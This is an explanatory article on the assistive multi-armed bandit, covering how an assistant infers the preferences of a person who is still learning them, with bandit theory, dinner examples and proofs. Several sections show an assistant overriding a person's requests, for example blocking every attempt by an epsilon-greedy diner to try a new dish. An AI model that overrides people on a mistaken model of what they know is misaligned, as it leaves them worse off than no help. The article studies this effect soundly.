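# Assisting People Who Are Still Learning What They Want

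## What does it mean to help someone who is still learning what they want?

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what people want from what they do. Any system that acts on someone's behalf depends on it, from a film recommender to a household robot, and most of its methods assume that people already know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) examines a case where that assumption fails. A personal robot is helping someone who is trying different desk layouts to see what works. If the robot treats every layout as one its owner likes, it will infer the wrong preferences. A robot that allows for the experimenting is more likely to infer the right ones. Unlike a robot that only imitates, it can also show the owner a layout they had not considered, perhaps one that is better for their posture.

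### Reading wants off choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gave the field its standard methods, defines the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Economists had the idea much earlier, when Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025), its appeal is that purchases are better evidence of taste than what people report about themselves. Choices are still routinely read as preferences. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026), for example, watching one film on Netflix and not others can count as a preference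 for the film watched.

People make mistakes when choosing, so the methods usually assume noisy optimality, meaning that the person knows the best option and picks it most often, with random slips. Chan and colleagues use a simple version in which the person takes the best option with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε (epsilon, a small number such as 0.1). Another version treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). Better options are then more likely, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 5, someone choosing between options worth 0.9 and 0.55 takes the better one about 85% of the time.

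Both versions misplace the error in the case of the desk. They describe a person who knows what each layout is worth and sometimes chooses badly, whereas the owner chooses a layout because its worth is unclear. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that the Boltzmann model captures an inability to optimise but does not, on its own, model learning or exploration. Their example is a film viewer who samples a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are the best. A recommender that treats the early viewing as a settled preference will conclude that the viewer likes a bit of everything.

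### Trying and settling

Statisticians and computer scientists use a standard model, the multi-armed bandit, for someone who must choose repeatedly without knowing what the options are worth. The name comes from an old nickname for the slot machine. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to William R. Thompson, who in 1933 objected to the cruelty of medical trials that never adjust who gets which drug as results come in. The name dates from research on learning in the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush ran mice through a T-shaped maze and then had people play a machine with two levers and unknown payoffs.

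*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version of the problem. A learner chooses among K options, called arms, over T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's probability distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the learner. The problem is difficult because the learner sees only the reward from the arm it picks, so someone who always picks the first arm never finds out whether the second is better. Exploration means trying an arm to learn about it, and exploitation means picking the arm that looks best so far.

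Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the tension with a player who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever paid $10 twice and the right lever paid $10 once, for averages of $4 and $2 per pull. The right lever may be worse, or its lower average may be due to chance, and five pulls of each are too few to tell.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm:

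R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round t. A decent learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Only an outsider who knows the best arm can compute regret, because the learner doesn't know which arm is best.

The greedy rule picks whichever arm has the highest average so far. After an unlucky start, it can settle on a mediocre arm and never correct the mistake, because it gets no new evidence about the arms it has stopped trying.

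Epsilon-greedy is a crude fix for this. The learner follows the greedy rule except in a small share ε of rounds, when it chooses at random. If ε never changes, the random choices continue forever and regret grows in proportion to time, according to the survey *Online Learning* (2018). Slivkins instead shrinks ε roughly as t^(−1/3), which keeps regret on the order of T^(2/3). With a better-tuned schedule, regret grows only logarithmically if the learner knows in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the rest.

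The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule explores more selectively. It adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average, √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried that arm, and picks the arm with the highest total. An arm can have the highest total because its average is high or because it has been tried only a few times, and Slivkins argues that either is a reason to try it. Regret under this rule grows only as about √(K·T·log T), because the learner stops trying arms that have clearly done badly.

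An assistant sees different behavior under each of these rules. An epsilon-greedy person's odd choices are random, so they look just like slips. A person following something like UCB makes odd choices on purpose, picking the options they know least about.

### The known dish and the new one

Suppose a person eats at the same restaurant every week. One dish, an old favourite, satisfies them with probability 0.55. For a new dish on the menu, they consider every satisfaction rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Lattimore and Szepesvári would call this a one-armed bandit because one of the two payoffs is known, while Chan and colleagues count it as one and a half arms.

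On average the new dish should satisfy half the time, so ordering it once gives up 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 of a satisfying meal. In return, the person gets evidence about whether to switch. Starting from a uniform belief, the estimate after s good meals in n tries is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With probability one half the meal satisfies, and the estimate for the new dish rises to 2/3. The person then keeps ordering it and gains 2/3 − 0.55, or about 0.117, at every later meal. With probability one half the meal disappoints, the estimate drops to 1/3, and the person goes back to the favourite with no further loss. So one try adds 0.5 × 0.117, or about 0.058, to the expected value of each later meal.

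If this is the last visit, trying the new dish is a mistake. If two meals remain, including the one where the person tries it, the gain of 0.058 exceeds the loss of 0.05. With ten meals left, trying it once is worth about 0.475 of a satisfying meal, even if the person never reconsiders after that first taste. The new dish is the worse choice for any single evening, but it is still right to try it when more meals remain, because the person can keep ordering it if they like it and stop if they don't.

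A greedy person never finds this out. They order the favourite every week because the new dish's estimated rate of 0.50 is below the favourite's 0.55, even though there is a 45% chance that the new dish is better. Averaged over the new dish's possible rates, they miss out on about 0.10 satisfying meals on every visit, compared with someone who knew both rates. An epsilon-greedy person with ε = 0.1 has a one-in-twenty chance of ordering the new dish each week, so they first try it after twenty weeks on average.

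UCB errs in the opposite direction. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the bonus as √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the current round and nᵢ is the number of times option i has been tried. If the favourite gets no bonus, since nothing about it is uncertain, a diner who follows the rule exactly will eat twenty-one disappointing plates of the new dish in a row before giving up. The rule's guarantees concern long runs, and it is a poor model of how anyone chooses dinner.

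One taste is also weak evidence. Pandya and colleagues note that people may not know how they feel about Romanian food until they visit a restaurant, and even then the visit may have been unusually good or bad. In the two-dish case, the new dish still has a 20% chance of being the better one after a disappointing first plate, and a 30% chance of being the worse one after a satisfying first plate.

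The example now includes an assistant that sees the orders but not whether the meals were satisfying. The table gives the probability it should assign, by Bayes' rule, to the new dish being better. One column assumes noisy optimality with ε = 0.1, and the other assumes a person who tries the new dish once and then orders whichever dish looks better.

| Orders so far | Assuming noisy optimality | Assuming a learner |
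|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| New | 94% | 45% |
| New, then new again | over 99% | 70% |
| New, then the favourite | 45% | 20% |

The second row is a small version of the desk problem. The person ordered the new dish before ever tasting it, so the order holds no information about whether they will like it, but the noisy-optimality assumption makes the assistant nearly certain that they will. In the last row, the two orders cancel out under that assumption, while for a learner the return to the favourite is a sign that the meal was bad. The learner column also has a weakness, because it relies on knowing how this person goes about trying things, which an assistant will rarely know.

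### Unknown, changing or made on the spot

In the dish example, the person has a fact to discover, because their satisfaction rate for the new dish exists before the first bite and doesn't change afterwards. "They don't know what they want" can also describe two other conditions, and what helps in one may be useless in another.

When tastes are fixed but unknown, experience works like measurement. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose liking for each good is constant and hidden from her. Each experience gives her a noisy reading of the total value of what she consumed, and she estimates the separate values by least squares, the ordinary method of fitting a line to data. Because her tastes don't change, old readings stay valid. But if she nearly always consumes two goods together, she learns what the pair is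 worth and very little about the value of either one.

When tastes change, old evidence about them goes out of date. Someone can truly love a dish in March and be tired of it by June. Bandit theory has models for this, and Slivkins lists some in which rewards drift randomly over time and others in which they can change only by a limited amount each round. A person whose tastes change has good reason to retry dishes they once rejected, which would be wasteful if their tastes were fixed and the evidence already strong. Regret also becomes a doubtful measure. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that defining it by comparing a learner with the best single option builds in an assumption of constancy.

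Constructed preferences form in the act of choosing. When a diner has to pick between two dishes they have never thought about, the wording of the menu or the waiter's tone can decide the choice. The diner had no preference to discover beforehand, so an assistant that asks "which do you prefer?" may be helping to produce the answer it records.

It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they are learning their tastes, changing them, or constructing them. Someone who orders a new dish twice and then goes back to their favourite may have had a bad second plate, grown bored, or listened to a different waiter. Della Lena and colleagues model a consumer whose tastes never change but who experiences goods in bundles. A surprise about one good changes her estimate of others, so her stated valuations can shift or locally contradict each other. Researchers often take such patterns as evidence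 of constructed preferences. The result doesn't show that constructed preferences don't exist, but it does mean that unstable choices alone are poor evidence for them.

The formal work on assisting learners deals mostly with tastes that are unknown but fixed. Chan and colleagues cite both changing preferences and learning about one's preferences as motivation, but in their model, where a person suggests an arm and a robot decides which one to pull, the arms' average rewards are set at the start and never change. The slot machines in the study by Pandya and colleagues have constant odds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a single true reward function that the learner gradually comes to act on.

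## How does the assistive multi-armed bandit model the problem?

Chan and colleagues start from an ordinary bandit and divide the learner's role between a person and an assistant. The person sees every reward, but the assistant, which never sees any, makes the final choice of which arm to pull.

### One round

Before play begins, a random draw from a prior distribution p sets θ, the reward parameters of the N arms. Neither party sees θ, and it never changes. Each round t then has three steps:

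1. The person suggests an arm, h_t. The suggestion can depend on every arm pulled so far and every reward it paid: a₁, r₁, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, a_t, which may be a different one. It has only the suggestions and its own past actions to go on: h₁, a₁, …, h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, h_t.
3. The arm pays a reward r_t, and the person sees both a_t and r_t.

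The paper likens this to teleoperation, in which a human works the controls and a machine turns the commands into movement. The human and the assistant share the goal of low regret for the pair. Regret has the same formula as in an ordinary bandit and counts only the arms that the assistant pulls. A bad suggestion therefore adds to regret only if the assistant carries it out.

The model leaves out two things that matter at a real dinner. People may mind being overridden, but in the model rewards depend only on the action, so a meal is equally likely to satisfy them whether or not they asked for it. People can also say that the fish was awful, but in the model they can only suggest what to eat. If the assistant could collect an honest rating after each meal, it would face an ordinary bandit problem. The model suits systems that record what people choose but get no feedback afterwards.

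### Five weeks of dinners

The diner from the earlier example, with the 0.55 favourite and the untried new dish, is greedy, and an assistant now places the order. The assistant knows the favourite's rate, the diner's starting beliefs and that the diner is greedy. Suppose there are five weekly meals, and the new dish satisfies the diner the first two times it is ordered and disappoints the next two.

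| Week | Diner's estimate for the new dish | Suggestion (h) | Assistant's estimate, after the suggestion | Action (a) | Reward (r), seen only by the diner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | favourite | 0.50 | new | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | new | 0.67 | new | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | new | 0.75 | new | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | new | 0.75 | new | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | favourite | 0.50 | favourite | 1 |

In week 1 the assistant overrides the diner, who would otherwise never taste the new dish. The assistant learns nothing from the diner's suggestion that week, since a greedy diner with these beliefs would always ask for the favourite. When the diner suggests the new dish in week 2, the assistant infers that the first meal was good, because a disappointing one would have sent the diner back to the favourite. By the same reasoning, it learns from the week 3 suggestion that the second meal was good too.

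In week 4, the assistant can't tell from the diner's request how the third meal went. After two good meals, the diner's estimate for the new dish stays above 0.55 whether or not the third is good, so they ask for it again. The third meal was disappointing, so the diner's estimate has fallen to 0.60, but the assistant's remains at 0.75. In week 5, the diner suggests the favourite again. Only two disappointments in a row could have caused this, so the assistant learns of both.

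If the new dish's true rate is 0.7, the pair's regret over the five weeks is 0.15, all of it from the last meal. Following every suggestion of a greedy diner would have meant ordering the favourite all five times, for a regret of 0.75.

### Tracking someone else's learning

The week 4 gap shows why the assistant can't simply keep a running estimate of how good each arm is. Chan and colleagues treat its task as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the decision-maker cannot directly see the situation, called the state. The decision-maker has to act on probabilities about the state and update them as clues come in.

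The hidden state consists of θ, the true rewards, and the person's internal state, which is what they have retained from past rewards. The person's suggestions give the assistant evidence about both. For the greedy diner, the internal state reduces to one number, the count of new dishes that satisfied, because the assistant already knows how many it has ordered.

The assistant needs both parts because suggestions come from the person's experience and reflect θ only indirectly. A dish with a true rate of 0.7 can disappoint twice in four tries, and the diner will then ask for something else. The assistant's actions also change the hidden state. Ordering the new dish gives the diner a meal and adds to the experience behind their next suggestion.

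The number of possibilities the assistant must track grows quickly with the number of pulls. Suppose there are four arms with yes-or-no rewards, and the assistant has spread fifty pulls evenly over them. It knows how often it pulled each arm but not how often each one gave a reward, so the person could have seen any of about 33,000 combinations of reward counts. Chan's undergraduate thesis, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), tried a general-purpose POMDP planner on a four-armed bandit lasting only fifteen rounds. The planner improved results for one of the five simulated people and worsened them for the other four. For the 2019 paper, Chan and colleagues instead used simulated games to train a neural network that learned which information to keep.

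All of this assumes that the assistant knows how the person learns. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to a real person's strategy, and that their simulations use simple rules as a substitute.

### No easier than an ordinary bandit

A single learner who sees all the rewards and knows the rules that both the person and the assistant follow can achieve whatever the pair can. After any history, this learner can work out what the person would have suggested and how the assistant would have responded, then pull the same arm. The pair can't always match the single learner, because the person's suggestions may not contain enough information for the assistant to reconstruct the rewards.

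The limits on ordinary bandits therefore also apply to the pair. In an ordinary bandit, no strategy can keep its regret growing more slowly than log T for every possible setting of the rewards, so no assistant can guarantee better. Helping someone who already knows what they like is much easier, even though the assistant sees no rewards here too. As long as such a person suggests the best arm most often, some assistant can keep total regret finite however long the game lasts.

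An assistant that carries out every suggestion does exactly as well as the person would alone. In the five-week example, the greedy diner alone can expect 2.75 satisfying meals, while the best strategy for someone who sees every outcome yields 2.96. In this small case, an assistant that knows the diner is greedy can also reach 2.96 without ever learning directly how a meal went. This depends on the diner being consistent. If the diner sometimes ordered at random, the assistant couldn't be sure whether a return to the favourite meant a bad meal or a random choice.

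### Taking turns and acting first

In the version described so far, the assistant gives up nothing to hear the person's suggestions, because it hears one every round and can still do something else. Chan and colleagues also consider two arrangements in which the assistant has to give something up to hear from the person.

In the turn-taking version, the person and the assistant alternate, and neither can override the other's choice. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* gives two reasons to expect this version to be harder. The assistant has to act in the early rounds, when it knows little, and the person has to act in the late rounds, when the pair may already have found the best arm and a random mistake would only reduce the reward.

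In the preemptive version, the assistant goes first each round and either pulls an arm or lets the person pull one. It sees the person's choice only when it lets them pull, so it faces its own trade-off between exploration and exploitation, in which exploring means watching the person.

Chan's thesis used this arrangement from the start and illustrates it with morning drinks. Someone likes either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The drink they like is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and making it themselves subtracts 0.1. Each morning a robot can make one of the drinks or let the person make their own. If the person knew their taste, the robot's best plan would be to wait a day, see what they made, and make that drink every morning afterwards. With a person who doesn't know, the same plan repeats a random first guess and averages 0.5 a day. That is worse than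 no help, since a person left alone soon learns their taste and then gets 0.9 a day.

The better plan is for the robot to make either drink on the first day, which is enough to teach the person which one they like. On the second day the robot lets the person make a drink and observes which one they choose. From the third day on, the robot makes that drink, and the person gets the full 1 every day.

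The assistants Chan and colleagues trained for the preemptive version behaved in much the same way on a larger scale. They tried the arms evenly on the person's behalf, let the person choose for a while, and then kept pulling the arm that looked best. An assistant trained to help someone who already knew the best arm skipped the opening trials.

### A shared goal that neither party knows

The assistive bandit is an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment to maximise a shared reward function. The assistant has the same goal as the human by definition, so the difficulty comes from what the assistant doesn't know.

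The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The human learns θ before the first move, while the robot starts with only a prior over it, so the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51 would make two staples if working alone. But a robot that saw two staples would probably make 90 more, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 but signals that they are nearly indifferent, which leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

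The person can send that signal only because they know their own number is 0.49. The diner in week 1 has nothing comparable to send. A learner can pass on only what has happened to them so far, so the assistant may have to arrange an experience first and then watch the reaction.

Recent work on assistance games mostly still assumes that the human knows the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the human can reveal the exact goal to the robot with a single well-chosen move. This avoids the heavy computation that POMDPs usually require, but it depends on the human having a settled goal.

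In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the person's preference can change from round to round, but the person always sees the current one before acting, and the assistant observes the reward each round. This is nearly the reverse of the assistive bandit, in which the person starts without knowing their preference and only the person sees the rewards.

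*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) makes a smaller change to what the assistant sees. The assistant can observe which class of reward an arm produces, and therefore how variable the arm is, but it has to learn how the person values the different rewards.

The model resembles CIRL because it grew out of doubts about one of CIRL's assumptions. In *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Chan recounts that Hadfield-Menell suggested the project in the summer of 2017, when Chan was an intern at a Berkeley research centre. It struck them as odd that CIRL assumes people know their own reward function, when it is hard to say whether you like durian before you have eaten any.

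In his first draft, Chan modified CIRL so that the human discovers the rewards by experiencing them, and called the result cooperative reinforcement learning. This model was more general than the assistive bandit because the environment could change as the human and robot acted. CIRL is the special case in which the human's first reward fully reveals θ. Chan also explained that the new problem is harder than CIRL because the robot needs probabilities over the human's beliefs about the rewards, rather than over the rewards themselves.

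ICML, a machine learning conference, rejected the paper in April 2018. Some reviewers objected that the framework was general but most of the experiments were on bandits, so Chan and co-authors narrowed it to bandits and renamed it. They presented that version at a conference on human-robot interaction in March 2019. Chan is now ambivalent about the change, which got the work published but, in Chan's view, removed most of what made the original interesting.

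The published paper does not cite the 2016 CIRL paper, even though Hadfield-Menell and Dragan co-wrote both. Chan has since written that CIRL did inspire the work, and that leaving out the citation was probably an overreaction to earlier reviewers.

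## When is it safe to follow the person's choices, and when does following them go wrong?

An assistant can follow someone's choices either by copying, which means carrying out each suggestion as it comes, or by counting, which means tallying all the person's suggestions so far and carrying out whichever option leads. The two rules usually produce the same order, but when the person asks for something unusual, copying carries out the request and counting overrides it.

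An assistant that copies the person's choices does exactly as well as the person would alone. It needs no theory of how the person chooses, so a bad theory can't mislead it. But it repeats all of the person's mistakes, and a diner who would never have tried the new dish still never tries it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the general point that an assistant can improve on someone's performance only by departing from their orders. Counting is about the simplest way to do that.

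### Counting for someone who knows what they like

Suppose a person suggests each option at a fixed rate, independently from one meal to the next, and suggests the best option most often. Chan and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that an assistant then has finite total expected regret if it counts the suggestions and chooses the most frequent one.

Write f\* for the rate at which the person suggests the best option and f for the rate of some worse one. The proof has four steps:

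1. Counting orders the worse option at meal t only if the person has suggested it at least as often as the best one. Score each suggestion +1 for the worse option, −1 for the best and 0 for anything else, and let S be the total after t suggestions. A mistake requires S ≥ 0.
2. For any positive λ, the quantity exp(λS) is at least 1 whenever S ≥ 0. So the probability that S ≥ 0 is no greater than the average value of exp(λS). Because the suggestions are independent, that average is (1 − f\* − f + f\*·e^(−λ) + f·e^λ)^t.
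3. Setting e^λ = √(f\*/f) makes the bracket as small as it can be, namely 1 − c, where c = (√f\* − √f)².
4. The chance of a mistake at meal t is therefore at most (1 − c)^t. Adding this up over all meals gives fewer than 1/c mistakes on average, and each one costs the difference in value between the two options.

With several worse options, the bounds add up:

Expected regret ≤ Σ (μ\* − μᵢ) / (√f\* − √fᵢ)²

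Suppose two dishes have satisfaction rates that differ by 0.3, and a person suggests the better one 70% of the time. Then c = (√0.7 − √0.3)² ≈ 0.083, so the bound on the expected lifetime loss from counting suggestions is 0.3/0.083, or about 3.6 satisfying meals. Copying the person loses an average of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 satisfying meals each time, or 90 over a thousand meals. If the latest suggestion settles any tie in the tally, an exact calculation puts the expected lifetime loss from counting at only about 0.8, which copying loses in nine meals.

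The benefit of counting depends on how strongly the person favors the better dish. At rates of 0.52 and 0.48, the bound rises to about 375. If the person suggests the worse dish more often, counting does worse than copying. For example, someone might suggest the better dish only 40% of the time, perhaps because the other is at the top of the menu. Copying then loses an average of 0.18 a meal, while counting soon settles on the wrong dish and loses the full 0.3.

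Proposition 3 requires less of the person. The suggestions no longer have to be independent or come at fixed rates, as long as the person suggests the best option most often in the long run. The conclusion is also weaker. The pair is consistent, meaning that the average loss per meal shrinks to zero, but the total loss may grow without limit.

The condition in Proposition 3 has to hold while the assistant is placing the orders. This makes no difference for someone who already knows what they like, but it matters for a learner, whose suggestions depend on which dishes they have been served. An epsilon-greedy diner who orders without an assistant eventually suggests the better dish most often, because their random choices keep giving them evidence about both dishes. An assistant that decides which of those choices go through also decides what evidence the diner gets.

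### A greedy learner gets stuck

Chan and colleagues prove that when an assistant applies the counting rule to a greedy learner, there is at least one bandit problem in which the pair is inconsistent, so the average loss per round never shrinks to zero (Proposition 4). Their proof uses a one-and-a-half-armed bandit like the two-dish example, where one option has a known value.

The proof first shows that if the person suggests the known option and the assistant carries it out, both will repeat those choices forever. The meal gives the person no new information, so their estimates don't change and they make the same suggestion next time. Meanwhile, the known option's lead in the tally grows. The proof then shows that this happens with positive probability even when the unknown option is better.

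With the usual numbers, it happens at the first meal. The greedy diner asks for the favourite, which then leads by one request to none, so the favourite arrives and nothing changes after that.

Bad luck can cause the same problem when the favourite is slightly worse. Suppose the favourite satisfies 45% of the time and the new dish 80%, but the diner doesn't know the new dish's rate. The greedy diner now starts with the new dish. One time in five, the first plate disappoints, the diner's estimate for the new dish falls to 1/3, and they ask for the favourite. Each dish then has one suggestion, and the latest suggestion breaks the tie. The diner eats the favourite from then on, losing an average of 0.35 a meal compared with the new dish.

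Proposition 4 doesn't show that counting harms learners, because in both cases the greedy diner would have got stuck without the assistant. In the second case, counting helps a little. Suppose the new dish satisfies once and then disappoints twice. The diner's estimate drops to 0.40, below the favourite's 0.45, so a diner eating alone would give up on the new dish for good. With a counting assistant, the tally is still three to one in favour of the new dish, so the diner gets another plate. If that plate is good, their estimate rises to 0.50. Over all possible outcomes, the diner ends up stuck on the favourite about 25% of the time alone and about 21% of the time with the assistant.

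Greedy learners get stuck in far more settings than this. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recounts the classic example, in which a learner tries each of two options once. If the better one fails and the worse one succeeds, the learner never goes back to the better one. With satisfaction rates of 0.8 and 0.55, that happens 11% of the time.

Even a large starting sample leaves some risk of settling on the worse option. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied a stream of customers who each read all the earlier reviews and pick whichever of two products looks better. Together, the customers act like a single greedy learner. When the products are close in quality and each starts with N reviews, the chance that nobody ever picks the better one is at least on the order of 1/√N, so a hundred times as many reviews lowers this minimum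 only tenfold. The problem remains when customers are moderately optimistic or pessimistic.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) attributes the trap to two chance events. Early samples of the other options must mislead the learner, and the observed average of the option it settles on must stay close to that option's true value. In the two-dish problem, the second condition always holds because the favourite's value is known.

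So Proposition 4 shows that counting can fail to help a person who would have gone wrong anyway. Chan and colleagues draw a broader lesson, that a learner's mistakes are "stateful and self-reinforcing" and that the usual model, which treats them as random slips, misses this. The lesson is sound, and the greedy diner is an example of it. But showing that an assistant can do harm requires an example in which the person would have found the better dish without it.

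### Overriding every attempt to explore

An epsilon-greedy diner is such a person. Suppose they choose between a new dish and their favourite at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), and otherwise ask for the favourite. The new dish would satisfy them 80% of the time and the favourite 55%, but until they taste the new dish, they ask for it only 5% of the time.

Without help, a diner who has one dinner a week has a 93% chance of trying the new dish within a year. The diner never stops making some choices at random, so they can still try the dish again after an unlucky first taste. In the long run, the diner orders the new dish 95% of the time and averages about 0.79 satisfying meals per visit.

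Now give the same diner a counting assistant. The new dish arrives only if it draws level in the tally, and there are two ways this can happen:

- The diner's very first suggestion is the new dish, which has a probability of 5%.
- The favourite takes the lead and the new dish later catches up. An option that gets 5% of the suggestions makes up a deficit of one against an option that gets 95% with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Since the favourite takes the lead 95% of the time, this adds another 5%.

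In the remaining 90% of runs, the diner still asks for the new dish two or three times a year, but the assistant overrides every attempt. The diner eats the favourite at every meal and gets 0.25 less per meal than the best choice would give, and nearly 0.24 less than they would have got without the assistant.

The assistant can't detect its mistake from the diner's suggestions. As long as the new dish never arrives, this diner asks for the favourite 95% of the time and the new dish 5% of the time. A diner who knows both dishes, prefers the favourite and slips with ε = 0.1 produces the same record. Overrides correct the second diner's slips, as in Proposition 1, but they stop the first diner from trying the new dish. More data can't separate the two, because their suggestions would differ only if the new dish arrived, and the overrides prevent that.

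A shorter memory hardly helps. If the assistant counted only the last ten suggestions, the new dish would need at least five of them to tie. At a rate of 5%, about one in 16,000 sets of ten has that many.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows literal orders. The paper also examines how performance suffers when the robot has the wrong model of what the person cares about or how rational they are, and it suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. The epsilon-greedy diner example supports this advice. The diner has simple preferences and acts sensibly on what they know, yet an assistant that misjudges how much they know does much worse than one that just takes the order.

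Hadfield-Menell's dissertation describes how a robot that overestimates how much information a person can provide about their own rewards can become permanently misaligned with that person. Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest something similar, since assistants trained to expect noisily optimal choices left most kinds of simulated learner worse off than no help.

### A thinning schedule of forced tries

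Under the remedy in Proposition 2, the assistant keeps counting but sets aside certain rounds in advance for trying each option, whatever the person suggests. Over time, the number of scheduled tries of each option must grow without limit, while the share of rounds spent on these tries must shrink to zero.

In the two-dish case, the assistant needs to force tries of only the new dish, since the value of the favourite is known. It could order the new dish at meals 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With several unknown dishes, each would have its own schedule, and no two schedules would use the same meal.

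The argument for consistency is that every option gets unlimited tries, so the person's average for each one approaches its true value, and eventually the option that looks best to them is the best. If they suggest that option most often, it will in time lead the tally, and the assistant will order it at every meal outside the schedule. The forced tries become so rare that they add nothing to the average loss in the long run.

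The proposition assumes the person is noisily greedy, meaning they suggest the option with the highest average so far more often than any other. Greedy and epsilon-greedy diners both qualify. The assistant doesn't need to know the value of ε, what the diner believed at the start or how any meal turned out. The remedy therefore needs much less information than solving the full planning problem, which requires a complete model of how the person learns.

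The condition excludes some people. Someone who switches after every disappointing meal, whatever the dish's overall record, may not be noisily greedy, and someone who mostly asks for whatever they have tried least is not. The proof doesn't cover people who aren't noisily greedy, though another assistant might be able to help them. An assistant can't learn anything from the requests of someone who asks for the favourite purely out of habit, whatever they have eaten.

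The table compares the three rules when the favourite satisfies 55% of the time and the new dish 80%. Each entry is the long-run loss per meal compared with always ordering the new dish.

| Person | Copying | Counting | Counting with forced tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the new dish is better, slips with ε = 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy learner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy learner, ε = 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.25 in at least 90% of runs | 0 |

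The zeros in the last column don't account for the meals wasted when the assistant has to keep ordering a dish the person may dislike. Over a thousand meals, the doubling schedule forces ten tries. If the new dish is worse than the favourite by 0.25, those tries waste 2.5 satisfying meals. If it is better by 0.25 and the diner never tastes it, the loss is 250. For dinner, at least, the forced tries therefore risk a small loss to avoid a much larger one. The comparison would be very different if a bad try could do lasting damage, which the bandit model leaves out.

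The remedy can also be slow. Suppose the first two tastes of the new dish disappoint, which happens one time in 25, and the next three, at meals 4, 8 and 16, are all good. After meal 16 the diner's estimate reaches 4/7, or about 0.57, and they start asking for the new dish. But by then the tally holds about sixteen suggestions, nearly all for the favourite, so the assistant keeps ordering the favourite until about meal 33, apart from the forced try at meal 32.

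A denser schedule speeds up the later corrections but requires more forced tries. If these fall on the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), the tenth taste comes at meal 100 and the twentieth at meal 400, compared with meals 512 and 524,288 on the doubling schedule. The first thousand meals then include 31 forced tries instead of ten. Hadfield-Menell notes that one such strategy can help anyone in this broad family of learners, which makes it fairly robust, but that it may take arbitrarily long to settle on the best option.

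### Explore, observe, exploit

The schedule in Proposition 2 is fixed in advance and never ends. An assistant that knows how many rounds there will be and how the person learns can do better by putting its forced tries at the start. Chan and colleagues found that neural networks learned to do this in training, without any instruction to explore.

Three phases appear in the preemptive game. In the explore phase, the assistant tries the arms evenly. In the observe phase, it watches what the person picks, and in the exploit phase, it sticks with that choice.

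The order matters because a person's choices become more informative as they gain experience. In the two-dish example, a diner who has tasted the new dish once prefers it to the favourite 80% of the time. This rises to about 90% after three tastes and 94% after five. An assistant that starts by observing sees a choice made before the diner has tasted the new dish.

The assistant trained for someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first phase. It would do badly with someone still learning, for the same reason that counting doesn't work for the epsilon-greedy diner.

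Chan tested how the phases adapt to different people in the tea-or-coffee game, played over fifteen mornings with the same cost of 0.1 for making one's own drink. A trained network met three simulated people:

- One learned their preference from a single drink and then always chose it. The network made one drink, let the person choose once, and took over on the third morning.
- One began with very low expectations of both drinks, so that whichever came first looked good by comparison and they never tried the other. The network made both drinks before letting the person choose.
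- One learned their preference from a single drink but then chose it only 80% of the time. The network made one drink and then watched at least two choices before taking over.

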